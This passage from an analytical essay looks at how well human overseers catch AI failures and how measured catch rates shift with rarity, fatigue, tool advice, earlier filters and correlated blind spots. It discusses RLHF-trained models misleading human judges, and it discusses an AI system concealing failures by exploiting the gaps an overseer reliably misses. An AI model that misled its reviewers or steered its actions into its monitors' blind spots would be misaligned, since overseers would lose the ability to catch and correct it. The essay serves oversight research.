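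Many people who oversee AI agents are busy in this way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user pursues her own goal while approving its actions, judging its accuracy and trying to foresee the consequences. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. Eight of them said they would like to leave it running while they did something else, largely because it was slow. An experiment in which people only review will probably overstate how often overseers catch failures while doing other work.

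Complacency also means that a measured catch rate goes out of date quickly. When a company replaces an AI system with a more reliable one, its overseers see fewer failures and have more reason to turn their attention to other tasks. They may then catch a smaller share of the remaining failures, even though the overseers and their instructions are the same.

### Time on watch

Mackworth (1948) studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. His participants watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They began missing more of the double steps within the first half-hour. Later researchers found this decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, in many other monitoring tasks.

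The vigilance decrement doesn't apply to every kind of oversight. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The decrement is therefore more relevant to someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than to someone reviewing a finished document. A permission prompt falls in between because it waits for an answer but arrives in a long series. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions.

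The AI system's behavior may change over a long session too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. One said that after 30 minutes or an hour, an agent has accumulated so much context that it starts doing things nobody asked for. If that is common, failures become more frequent just as the overseer tires, and an experiment with 20-minute sessions will miss both changes.

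### Wrong advice

Overseers increasingly have an AI tool that marks suspicious passages or recommends a verdict. When the tool is wrong, they can perform worse than they would without it. Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues (2004) had some readers examine mammograms with computer prompts and others without. Readers with prompts found fewer of the cancers that the computer had failed to mark, apparently because the missing marks reassured them.

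Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. Wrong prompts reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and the drop was larger for the least experienced radiologists than for the most experienced. Both experiments included far more wrong prompts than a radiologist would normally see. They show how much harm a wrong prompt does, but estimating the overall effect on the catch rate also requires knowing how often the tool is wrong.

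Newer evidence is less discouraging. Some of the law students in the default-judgment experiment had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and linked to the supporting passage in the case file. Worledge and colleagues report that these students overruled most of its wrong recommendations. They still accepted some errors that students without the assistant had avoided, but only in a few cases per requirement. Being able to check the cited passage probably helped, though the study didn't test the assistant without citations.

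An overseer's average catch rate can combine two very different rates, one for failures her tool flags and one for failures it misses. If she catches 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, her overall rate is 76% when the tool flags four-fifths of failures and 48% when it flags two-fifths. A published average therefore applies to another workplace only if the tool used there misses about the same share of failures as the tool in the study.

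### Loss of skill

An overseer who lets a machine do a task may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it than before.

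Critics replied that a before-and-after comparison can't isolate loss of skill. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later ones may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors' workload may also have changed. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss but a poor basis for estimating its size. It also measured how well doctors work unaided, which is related to but different from how well they catch an AI system's mistakes.

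Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer described their understanding of code they hadn't written as "very surface level". Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it all looked legitimate. Such a reviewer may be closer to the beginners in *Looks Fine to Me*, who caught 17% of silent defects, than to the advanced programmers, who caught 57%.

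Most published catch rates come from people who learned their jobs without AI. An organisation that expects to rely on human overseers for years should measure their catch rates again as more of them come to have learned their jobs with it.

### When checking stops being worth its cost

An overseer can also miss failures because looking for them no longer pays. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when this happens. Suppose that a share q of an AI system's drafts contain a defect. If a draft has one, a reviewer who searches steadily takes κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing a defect costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. Her chance of finding a defect that is there within V minutes is

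s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

At the start of her search, each minute gives her a chance of about q/κ of finding a defect, and each find saves c − R minutes. The search is worth starting only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1. The break-even error rate is therefore

q† = κ/(c − R).

In Lijo's example, checking a draft for defects takes 5 minutes on average, repairing a defect takes 10, and missing one loses 600. The break-even defect rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer drafts than that are defective, the reviewer saves time overall by not checking.

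Above the break-even rate, she should check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, at which point another minute costs as much as it saves. If she does, the share of drafts that go out with a missed defect is always q†, however good or bad the AI system is. Dividing by q gives the share of defects she misses, so her catch rate is 1 − q†/q. With the same numbers as before:

| Drafts with a defect | Minutes of checking per draft | Drafts that go out with a missed defect | Catch rate |
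|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 92% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 83% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |

Lijo emphasizes the third column, which shows that a better system makes the work faster but no cleaner until its error rate drops below break-even. The last column matters more for anyone using a catch rate measured elsewhere, because the same reviewer, with the same skill and no carelessness, catches 92% of defects when the system errs in one draft in ten and 15% when it errs in one in a hundred.

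The answer also depends on who loses time when a defect is missed. Suppose a missed defect wastes ten hours of the company's time, only one of which is the reviewer's. Her personal break-even rate is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, so she has no selfish reason to check a system that errs in 9% of drafts. Participants in an experiment usually lose nothing when they miss a defect, so they may check less than professionals do, unless the wish to do well makes up for it.

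The model allows one defect per draft and no false alarms, and its exact formulas fail if the chance of finding a defect changes during the search. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, which takes many audits to establish. She would need 352 audited drafts with no defects to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

Nobody has tested these predictions on people. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested some of them on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short financial briefs with company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its prompt gave the true error rate of 30%. When the prompt claimed 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40. It also tended to check either everything or nothing, instead of showing the predicted gradual increase in checking. These results come from one language model whose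 instructions stated the costs, so they are weak evidence about human reviewers.

### What developers check when the choice is theirs

Experienced developers seem to make similar trade-offs informally. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. These developers rarely watched their agents work. They reviewed the result afterwards, using shortcuts to avoid reading all of it. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd, and when the agent used a library they didn't know, they tended to trust it.

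How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line, because colleagues working on connected systems relied on that developer to know what the code did. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Corrections meant more reviewing, because an agent that fixes one problem may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again.

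Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits rather than being observed. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had less need to watch than someone whose agent runs for hours. The interviews can't give us a catch rate, but they show a difference between experiments and ordinary work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had been warned not to rely on the tests, and they nearly always did some checking of their own. A developer who treats passing tests as proof that the code works would miss all of those silent defects.

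A rate from an experiment in which everyone reviews everything therefore needs a correction:

catch rate at work = share of failures the overseer examines × catch rate among those she examines.

If a developer examines half of the failures and catches 39% of those, she catches about 20% of all failures. This calculation should use the share of failures she examines rather than the share of code she reads, because a developer who knows which changes are risky will examine more than half of the failures while reading half of the code.

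### Tools that are meant to help

Better tools could raise the catch rate, and the default-judgment experiment is good evidence that they sometimes do. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the AI assistant. On average, those with the assistant judged requirements 6.0% more accurately and 25.9% faster.

Accuracy reflects both catches and false alarms, but the paper gives enough detail to separate them. Five of the seven requirements had at least one defect, which gave each group 89 chances to catch one. Students without the assistant caught 67 (75%), and students with it caught 75 (84%). The false-alarm rate on these requirements fell from about 14% to about 8%, and d′, the signal detection measure of sensitivity, rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.4. The assistant helped students tell good filings from bad, whereas the bursts of frequent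 targets in Wolfe's experiments raised both hits and false alarms.

The gain in catches is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, that the creditor must not request more than it originally claimed. On another requirement, the students with the assistant caught one fewer defect than those without it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a tool for reviewing an AI agent's work. They ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer.

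The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

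For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each entry to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct verdicts out of 48.

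The paper's averages imply that those two verdicts came from fewer false alarms, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. With so few people, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

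The results may differ because the court's assistant read the filings separately from the creditors who wrote them, so it could contradict them, while the agent interface relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it, which gave the overseer no new sign of the mistake and some false reassurance. Participants could also use a browser and often redid the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have evened out the results from the two displays.

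Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the more people rely on AI agents, the more they lose the attention, judgment and skill that oversight needs. They think better tools would help but can't solve the problem alone, since explanations and logs are useful only to someone who can still question them. They recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI system's, practise regularly without AI, and rotate between tasks. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not test these remedies.

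The default-judgment result contradicts any general claim that AI assistance makes people worse reviewers. It doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, whose main concern is long-term use. The students worked for one four-hour session, including training, which is too short to lose a skill. An organisation could reasonably expect a similar tool to help its reviewers in their first weeks. To count on that benefit a year later, it would need to test the reviewers again, on both the failures the tool flags and those it misses.

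### A checklist for borrowing a catch rate

Most differences between an experiment and a job lower the catch rate, so a rate measured in an experiment is often more useful as an upper bound than as an estimate. Corrections for these differences should not simply be multiplied together, because they overlap. For example, when failures are rare, the system also looks more reliable and checking is less worthwhile.

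| Question to ask | If the answer is yes, the rate at work is probably |
|---|---|
| Are failures much rarer at work than in the study? | Lower, perhaps by more than half |
| Did participants look for a named type of error, while overseers must watch for anything wrong? | Lower |
| Do overseers have other tasks at the same time, or less time per item? | Lower |
| Are shifts longer, or do signs of failure vanish from the screen? | Lower, especially late in a shift |
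| Can overseers skip items or rely on passing tests? | Lower, in proportion to the failures they never examine |
| Does an AI tool advise them? | Higher for failures it flags, lower for failures it misses |
| Have they stopped doing the task by hand, or never learned to? | Lower, by an unknown amount |
| Do they know the work better than the participants did, or have more to lose from a miss? | Higher |

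## Correcting for failures that are selected to be hard to notice

A catch rate measured with the right people in the right conditions can still be wrong for the job, because the failures that reach an overseer at work are those that remain after others have been filtered out. A reviewer who would catch 80% of all of an AI system's failures might catch 73%, 40%, or even 94% of the remaining ones.

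### How the conspicuous failures disappear

The most familiar way that failures are selected to be hard to notice is through a filter, such as automated tests or a junior colleague's review. The overseer then sees only work that has already passed the tests or looked acceptable to the colleague.

Repairs have the same effect more slowly. Users report a failure, developers fix it, and the next version fails in ways that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic went through one such round with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using synthetic attacks from Apollo that had got past it, and Apollo then tested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version would have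 caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On these figures, most of the attacks that still get through would also have got through before the repair, and a few would not have. An overseer's catch rate on the original attacks would therefore describe a set of failures that the repair has since changed.

Repairs prompted by user reports probably reduce an overseer's catch rate more than automated tests do. Users report only the failures they notice, and the overseer, who is also a person, is likely to have blind spots more like theirs than like a test program's.

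Filters and repairs remove some failures and leave the others unchanged. Training and deliberate concealment can also change what a failure looks like, so they need separate treatment.

### Training on human approval

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to imitate their judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process can reward the language model for producing them.

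Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with small models that are now several generations old. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge short programs, with ten minutes each. The judges saw output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. On questions that both versions got wrong, their catch rates were:

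| Task and what the training rewarded | Catch rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, with a reward model built from general chat preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

The models hardly improved after RLHF. The judges used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540. Even so, their error rate across all the programs, correct and incorrect, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

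Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the judge's tests, and they were harder to read, so judges had to depend on those tests. In one example, the judge accepted the program from the model trained with RLHF, which passed 27% of the benchmark's own tests, but not the program from the model before RLHF, which passed 58%.

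Later work has undermined much of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The language model saw only the opening of each passage, which in roughly 87% of cases was too little to settle the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often work without the full text.

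Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the version with general chat preferences, using a newer model and complete passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of it gaming the reward. They also saw no sign of this when they used the newer model with shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed close to guessing. The missing text therefore may not be the whole explanation, and the original effect seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the part with human judges or the programming experiment. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback.

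Wen and colleagues collected real judgments of real output. These are decent evidence that people miss more failures when a model has learned to make its answers look right but can't get them right, though poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model. The study doesn't justify subtracting 20 points from a catch rate, but a company that trains its system on reviewers' approval has a reason to remeasure those reviewers' catch rate after each round of training.

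### Deliberate concealment

An outsider who has taken control of an AI agent may also try to keep a failure from being noticed, and so may the AI system itself if it pursues a goal that its overseers would block.

An average catch rate is of little use when failures are selected to be hard to notice, because it describes performance on failures that arrive more or less at random. Suppose an overseer reliably catches 99 kinds of harmful action and never catches the hundredth. Her average over the hundred kinds is 99%, but her catch rate is zero against an adversary who knows about the gap and exploits it.

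How close a real adversary comes to that worst case depends on what it knows and how freely it can choose. An adversary that can't tell which actions the overseer misses chooses nearly at random, so the average catch rate is a fair guide. One that can try repeatedly and see the results will gradually learn which actions the overseer misses. Some goals also leave little choice, because every way of reaching them is conspicuous. The useful number is therefore the overseer's lowest catch rate among the actions that would serve the adversary's purpose, and the formula in the next section can't calculate it.

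### The formula

When nobody is choosing the failures on purpose, we can calculate the effect of an earlier check. Each possible failure has a chance p that the human overseer catches it and a chance q that the earlier check does. Both vary from failure to failure.

A particular failure gets past the check with probability 1 − q and past both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), provided that the two act independently on that failure. Averaged over all failures, the share that gets past the check is E[1 − q] and the share that gets past both is E[(1 − p)(1 − q)], where E means "the average of". The overseer's miss rate on the remaining failures is the second of these divided by the first. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

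miss rate on remaining failures = E[1 − p] + Cov(p, q) / E[1 − q].

E[1 − p] is the overseer's ordinary miss rate, the share of failures she would miss if she saw all of them. A study without an earlier check measures this rate.

Cov(p, q), the *covariance*, describes how her chances and the check's vary together. It is the average, over all failures, of p minus its average multiplied by q minus its average. It is positive if the check tends to catch the same failures as she does, negative if the check tends to catch the ones she misses, and zero if there is neither tendency.

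E[1 − q] is the share of failures that the check lets through. Because the covariance is divided by this share, a given covariance causes a larger error when the check is good. The failures that get through a check that misses only 5% are unusual, and may look nothing like the original set.

The reviewer at the beginning caught 80 of 100 errors, 70 of which the tests would have stopped. In this formula, her ordinary miss rate is 0.20, the share of errors the tests let through is 0.30, and the covariance is 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.14. Her miss rate on errors that pass the tests is therefore 0.20 + 0.14/0.30, or about 67%.

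The formula needs independence only on each single failure, which is weaker than overall independence, but people can still violate it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same covariance to a radiologist who reads mammograms with a computer that marks suspicious areas. They doubted that she judges an area the same way whether or not the computer has marked it. An overseer who knows an item has passed a check may also look at it less carefully. If so, p should be her chance of catching the failure when she knows about the check, which is usually lower.

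### Two programs that fail together

The formula comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. If two versions each failed independently once in 1,000 uses, both would fail on the same use once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is usually wrong. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other still tend to stumble on the hard ones. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If one program has failed, the chance that another also fails is

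E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to the next. Variance can't be negative, so the second program is always at least as likely to fail after the first has failed. The two fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs, in which the average program fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of uses, but they do so on 0.37%, about a hundred times as often. When the first program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time.

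*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. A human overseer and an automated check use very different methods, and the formula for the overseer's miss rate is the paper's result with "misses a failure" in place of "fails on an input".

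An experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) supported the main prediction. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But in reviewing the results, Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. A second check can therefore be well worth having even if multiplying the two miss rates greatly exaggerates its benefit.

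### The same average with different blind spots

Two very different overseers can both catch 80% of failures on average. One misses failures mostly because her attention lapses now and then, while the other catches most kinds of failure almost every time but hardly ever notices a few kinds.

The *Beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can represent both. Under Beta(8,2), the overseer's chances of catching different failures cluster around the average. Her chance is between 57% and 96% for nine failures in ten, and below 50% for only 2% of failures. Under Beta(0.8,0.2), her chances concentrate near 0% and 100%. Her chance is above 90% for about three-fifths of failures, but below 50% for one in six, and close to zero for some.

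If an earlier check screens the failures before each overseer sees them, and has the same chance as she does of catching each one, then q = p. This is Eckhardt and Lee's case, and the covariance becomes the variance of p. For Beta(8,2), the variance is about 0.0145, so the overseer misses 0.20 + 0.0145/0.20, or 27%, of the failures that get past the check and catches 73%. For Beta(0.8,0.2), the variance is 0.08, so she misses 0.20 + 0.08/0.20, or 60%, and catches 40%.

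An exact match is an extreme assumption. If the check has the same average and spread as the overseer but its chances follow hers less closely, the catch rates on the remaining failures are:

| Correlation between the check's chances and hers | Beta(8,2) | Beta(0.8,0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact match) | 73% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 60% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| −0.25 | 82% | 90% |

The estimate for the overseer with occasional lapses barely needs correcting, whatever the check is like, but for the overseer with blind spots, the correction can matter more than anything else in the estimate.

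Having several people review the same failures can show which of the two a real overseer resembles. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of programmers who caught a silent defect in AI-written code ranged from 8% to 75% across six defects. The variance of p is roughly 0.034 after subtracting the variation expected by chance with about 12 people per defect. If an earlier check with the same strengths and weaknesses as these programmers had already removed the defects it caught, the programmers' catch rate on the rest would fall from 39% to about 34%. Six defects are too few for a firm figure, and the method can't detect a blind spot that none of the six touches.

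The difference between lapses and blind spots also helps in judging claims that people and machines make "uncorrelated" errors. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory much safer because it doesn't get tired or stop noticing routine dangers. In one example, a person who spots 80% of hazards works with an AI system that spots 70%, and together they miss 6%. That figure (20% × 30%) assumes their errors are independent. Without that assumption, they could miss anywhere from 0% to 20% of hazards.

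Radpour's reasoning is sound for lapses. Fatigue makes a person miss hazards more or less regardless of what they are, and an AI system that never tires will catch many of those. But two checkers with entirely different weaknesses can still miss the same hazard if it is hard for both to detect, and the covariance comes from such hazards. Radpour does warn that people can repeat an AI system's errors by deferring to its output, but a hazard that is hard for both to detect can lead to correlated errors even when the person doesn't defer.

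### What Anthropic's totals suggest

It is rare for anyone to publish how a person and an automated check each did on the same set of failures. Anthropic gives enough totals to work it out for its study of dangerous commands in permission prompts. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction from the overall totals gives the rest:

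| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 137 (14.6%) of the 937 commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that it missed. Both percentages are calculated from Anthropic's numbers, not reported by the company. If auto mode's misses had been no harder for people to catch than other commands, testers would have blocked about 16 of them.

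The 5.2% rate comes from the smaller group, which has only 116 commands, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The 95% interval for the gap between the two rates runs from about 3 to 13 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The covariance is only about 0.009, but dividing it by the 11% of commands that auto mode let through adds more than 8 points to the miss rate. That cuts the catch rate, already low at 13.6%, by more than half.

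Besides shared blind spots, another possible explanation is that some of the 116 commands may not have been very dangerous, in which case the testers and auto mode were both right to let them through. Suppose all six of the testers' blocks were of dangerous commands. Their catch rate on dangerous commands would then reach 14.6% only if about 41 of the 116 were dangerous, which would mean that about two-thirds of auto mode's apparent misses were labelling mistakes. That seems a lot for a set that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, but a smaller number of debatable commands could account for part of the gap.

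Session length is less likely to explain a link between testers' errors and auto mode's. Testers blocked fewer commands late in a session, which would create a link if auto mode also did worse late, but Anthropic reports that auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

The interval also depends on the 1,053 commands being independent evidence. If the vendor repeated a short list of commands, most of the 116 misses might come from two or three of them, and the low rate might reflect something peculiar to those. The post doesn't say how many commands were distinct, so the true uncertainty may be much larger than the interval.

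The testers also saw the full mix of commands, including everything auto mode would have stopped. If people saw only what the classifier lets through, they would see dangerous commands about one-ninth as often, and this rarity would make them miss a larger share. Their catch rate would then probably be below 5.2%, if that figure is right.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors have long known of a similar problem with diagnostic tests. A test's *sensitivity*, the medical counterpart of a catch rate, is the share of sick people it identifies as sick. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned that sensitivity depends on which patients a study includes. For example, a blood test that detects nearly all advanced tumours but few early ones will look excellent in a study of hospital patients and do badly in a screening programme. This *spectrum effect* also applies to patients whom an earlier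 test has cleared, because any disease they have is less likely to be obvious.

The comparison with early disease fails in one respect, because a subtle AI failure need not be mild. Early disease is often less dangerous for the moment, and there may be time to find it at the next visit. But a command that quietly sends out a company's passwords does as much harm as one that does so openly.

A practical remedy, also from medicine, is to report sensitivity separately for each stage of disease. Anyone who knows the mix of stages in a new group of patients can then calculate the expected sensitivity for that group. Strigini and colleagues proposed a similar method for mammography. The trial that prompted their work had a far higher proportion of cancers than screening, where it is less than 1%, so they wanted to estimate how readers and computers perform on each class of case and then combine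 the results according to the mix of cases in practice.

We can estimate an overseer's catch rate the same way, by sorting failures into types, measuring her catch rate on each, and weighting the types by how often they get past the check. This corrects for the covariance between types but not within them. If the failures that get past the check are the hardest of their type for her to catch, the estimate will still be too high.

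### When the check and the overseer miss different things

The weighting can also move the estimate upwards. Take a system that writes business reports, and imagine 100 failures of two kinds:

| | Arithmetic slips | Foolish recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 65% | 95% |
| Automated check's catch rate | 98% | 20% |
| Failures left after the check | 1 | 40 |

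The reviewer's average catch rate over all the failures is 80%. Nearly all the failures that get past the check are of the kind she is good at catching, so her catch rate on them is about 94%. The covariance between a failure getting past the check and her missing it is −0.0585. Dividing this by 0.41, the share of failures that get past the check, gives about −0.14, so her miss rate is 14 points lower on those failures than on all failures.

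A designer who wants the pair to catch as many failures as possible should therefore consider which failures a check catches as well as how many. Strigini and colleagues note that a computer aid could be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest, even if it did much worse than other aids on the rest.

Showing that a real check has this property is harder. ecancer's *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast cancer screenings* describes research in which radiologists relied mostly on brightness and shape when looking for one type of lesion, while AI systems used tiny details scattered across the image, many of them in areas the radiologists thought unimportant. Different cues make a smaller covariance plausible, but they don't make it negative, because a faint lesion may show both kinds of cue only weakly.

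Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's set and negative for another in which the researchers had planted the errors. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case "rather a contrived one" and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They were writing about pairs of programs, which probably have more in common than a program and a person do, but their caution still seems right as a default. An estimate that relies on a negative covariance should include data on how the overseer and the check each performed on the same failures.

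### Errors that every AI reviewer missed

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI set-ups review them, including two commercial reviewing tools. Some set-ups used the same model with and without extra reasoning. The best set-up caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All 11 together caught 93 and missed seven.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting text. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures, so readers could no longer rule out that the researchers had picked their results selectively.

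Litvak stresses that the systems' errors are only partly correlated, and the increase from 71 to 93 supports this. But the systems still miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. If one system from each of the five suppliers, with catch rates of 71%, 60%, 57%, 42% and 30%, missed errors independently, about 2 of the 100 would escape all five. At least seven did. Adding more systems of the same sort would therefore improve the catch rate predicted under independence much faster than the real one.

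Suppose a human reviewer checks for errors after the 11 set-ups have run. In a trial on the full set, she catches 80% of the 93 errors that at least one set-up found and 20% of the seven omissions that none found, or 76% overall. In actual use, only the omissions reach her, and she catches 20% of them. A trial of 100 errors in the original proportions would barely reveal this weakness, because only seven of the errors would be omissions.

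Litvak tested no human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would do that badly. A reader can notice an omission only if she expected something to be there. An experienced psychologist who looks for a registration statement in every paper might easily notice when one is missing, and the covariance could then be negative. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures. A reviewer from another field might not expect these things and would then miss the same errors as the machines.

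The benchmark also has the same weakness as Anthropic's set of commands. An AI system decided whether each review had identified a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions and did not go through all 100 errors by hand. If a few of the seven deletions removed something readers didn't need, missing them was not a failure. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, so some catches may have come from systems that flagged nearly everything. Systems that caught more errors did tend to make more comments.

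### When nobody has measured the overlap

Often the only figures available are two averages, one for the overseer and one for the check, from separate studies. They can't give the covariance, but they do limit how bad it can be. At worst, every failure that the overseer would miss is among those that get past the check. Her catch rate on the remaining failures is therefore at least

1 − (her ordinary miss rate / the check's miss rate),

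or zero if that is negative. For an overseer with an 80% average, this gives:

| The check catches | Her catch rate on the rest is at least |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% or more | 0% |

The reviewer who caught one in three errors after the tests was an example of this worst case. The limit is useful when the check is weak. Once the check is as good as the overseer, their average catch rates are compatible with the overseer catching none of the failures that the check misses. A safety argument that multiplies their miss rates then depends entirely on the assumption that their misses are independent.

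An evaluator can correct for this selection by counting how many of the check's misses the overseer catches. If the failures are representative, that count gives the answer directly, without a formula. Collecting enough misses is difficult, though. Anthropic's study needed 1,053 dangerous commands to produce 116 that auto mode missed, and with a check that caught 99% it would have needed about 11,600 to produce as many. A company could instead start from misses it already knows about, but those are probably easier to notice than the ones it hasn't found, because somebody noticed them.

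## Handling failures that develop slowly

The failures discussed so far are single items that an overseer either stops or lets through. Other failures build up gradually, with no single point at which an overseer catches or misses them. For example, a benefits office's AI system might refuse slightly more valid claims each month because people's circumstances have changed since its developers trained it. The office will almost certainly find out eventually, but by then some applicants may have lost their homes, and paying them what they were owed won't undo that.

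It is more useful to ask whether someone caught a slow-developing failure while the harm could still be undone than whether anyone caught it at all. The answer to the second question depends mostly on how long we wait.

### Detection delay and the time available

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a failure to the moment someone recognises it. The *time available* runs from the same start to the point where nobody can undo the harm. Responding takes time too, so an overseer catches a slow failure only if

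detection delay + response time ≤ time available.

The catch rate is the share of failures that overseers recognise and respond to before the harm is permanent. It can't be calculated from the average recognition delay alone. Suppose two offices both take 10 weeks on average to recognise a problem, the harm becomes permanent after 12 weeks, and response time is ignored. If the first office always takes 10 weeks, it catches every failure. If the second takes 2 weeks half the time and 18 weeks the other half, it catches 50%.

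Often there is no single deadline for fixing the failure. Each wrongly refused applicant has her own, which depends on how long her savings last and how long her landlord will wait for rent. The useful figure is then the number of people whose deadlines pass before the office fixes the system, which grows with every week of delay.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list four indicators of whether people can intervene in time:

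| Indicator | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long the AI system's output takes to have a significant effect | Seconds, minutes, hours and so on |
| Observability | How well people can understand the system's internal state | 0 (a black box) to 5 |
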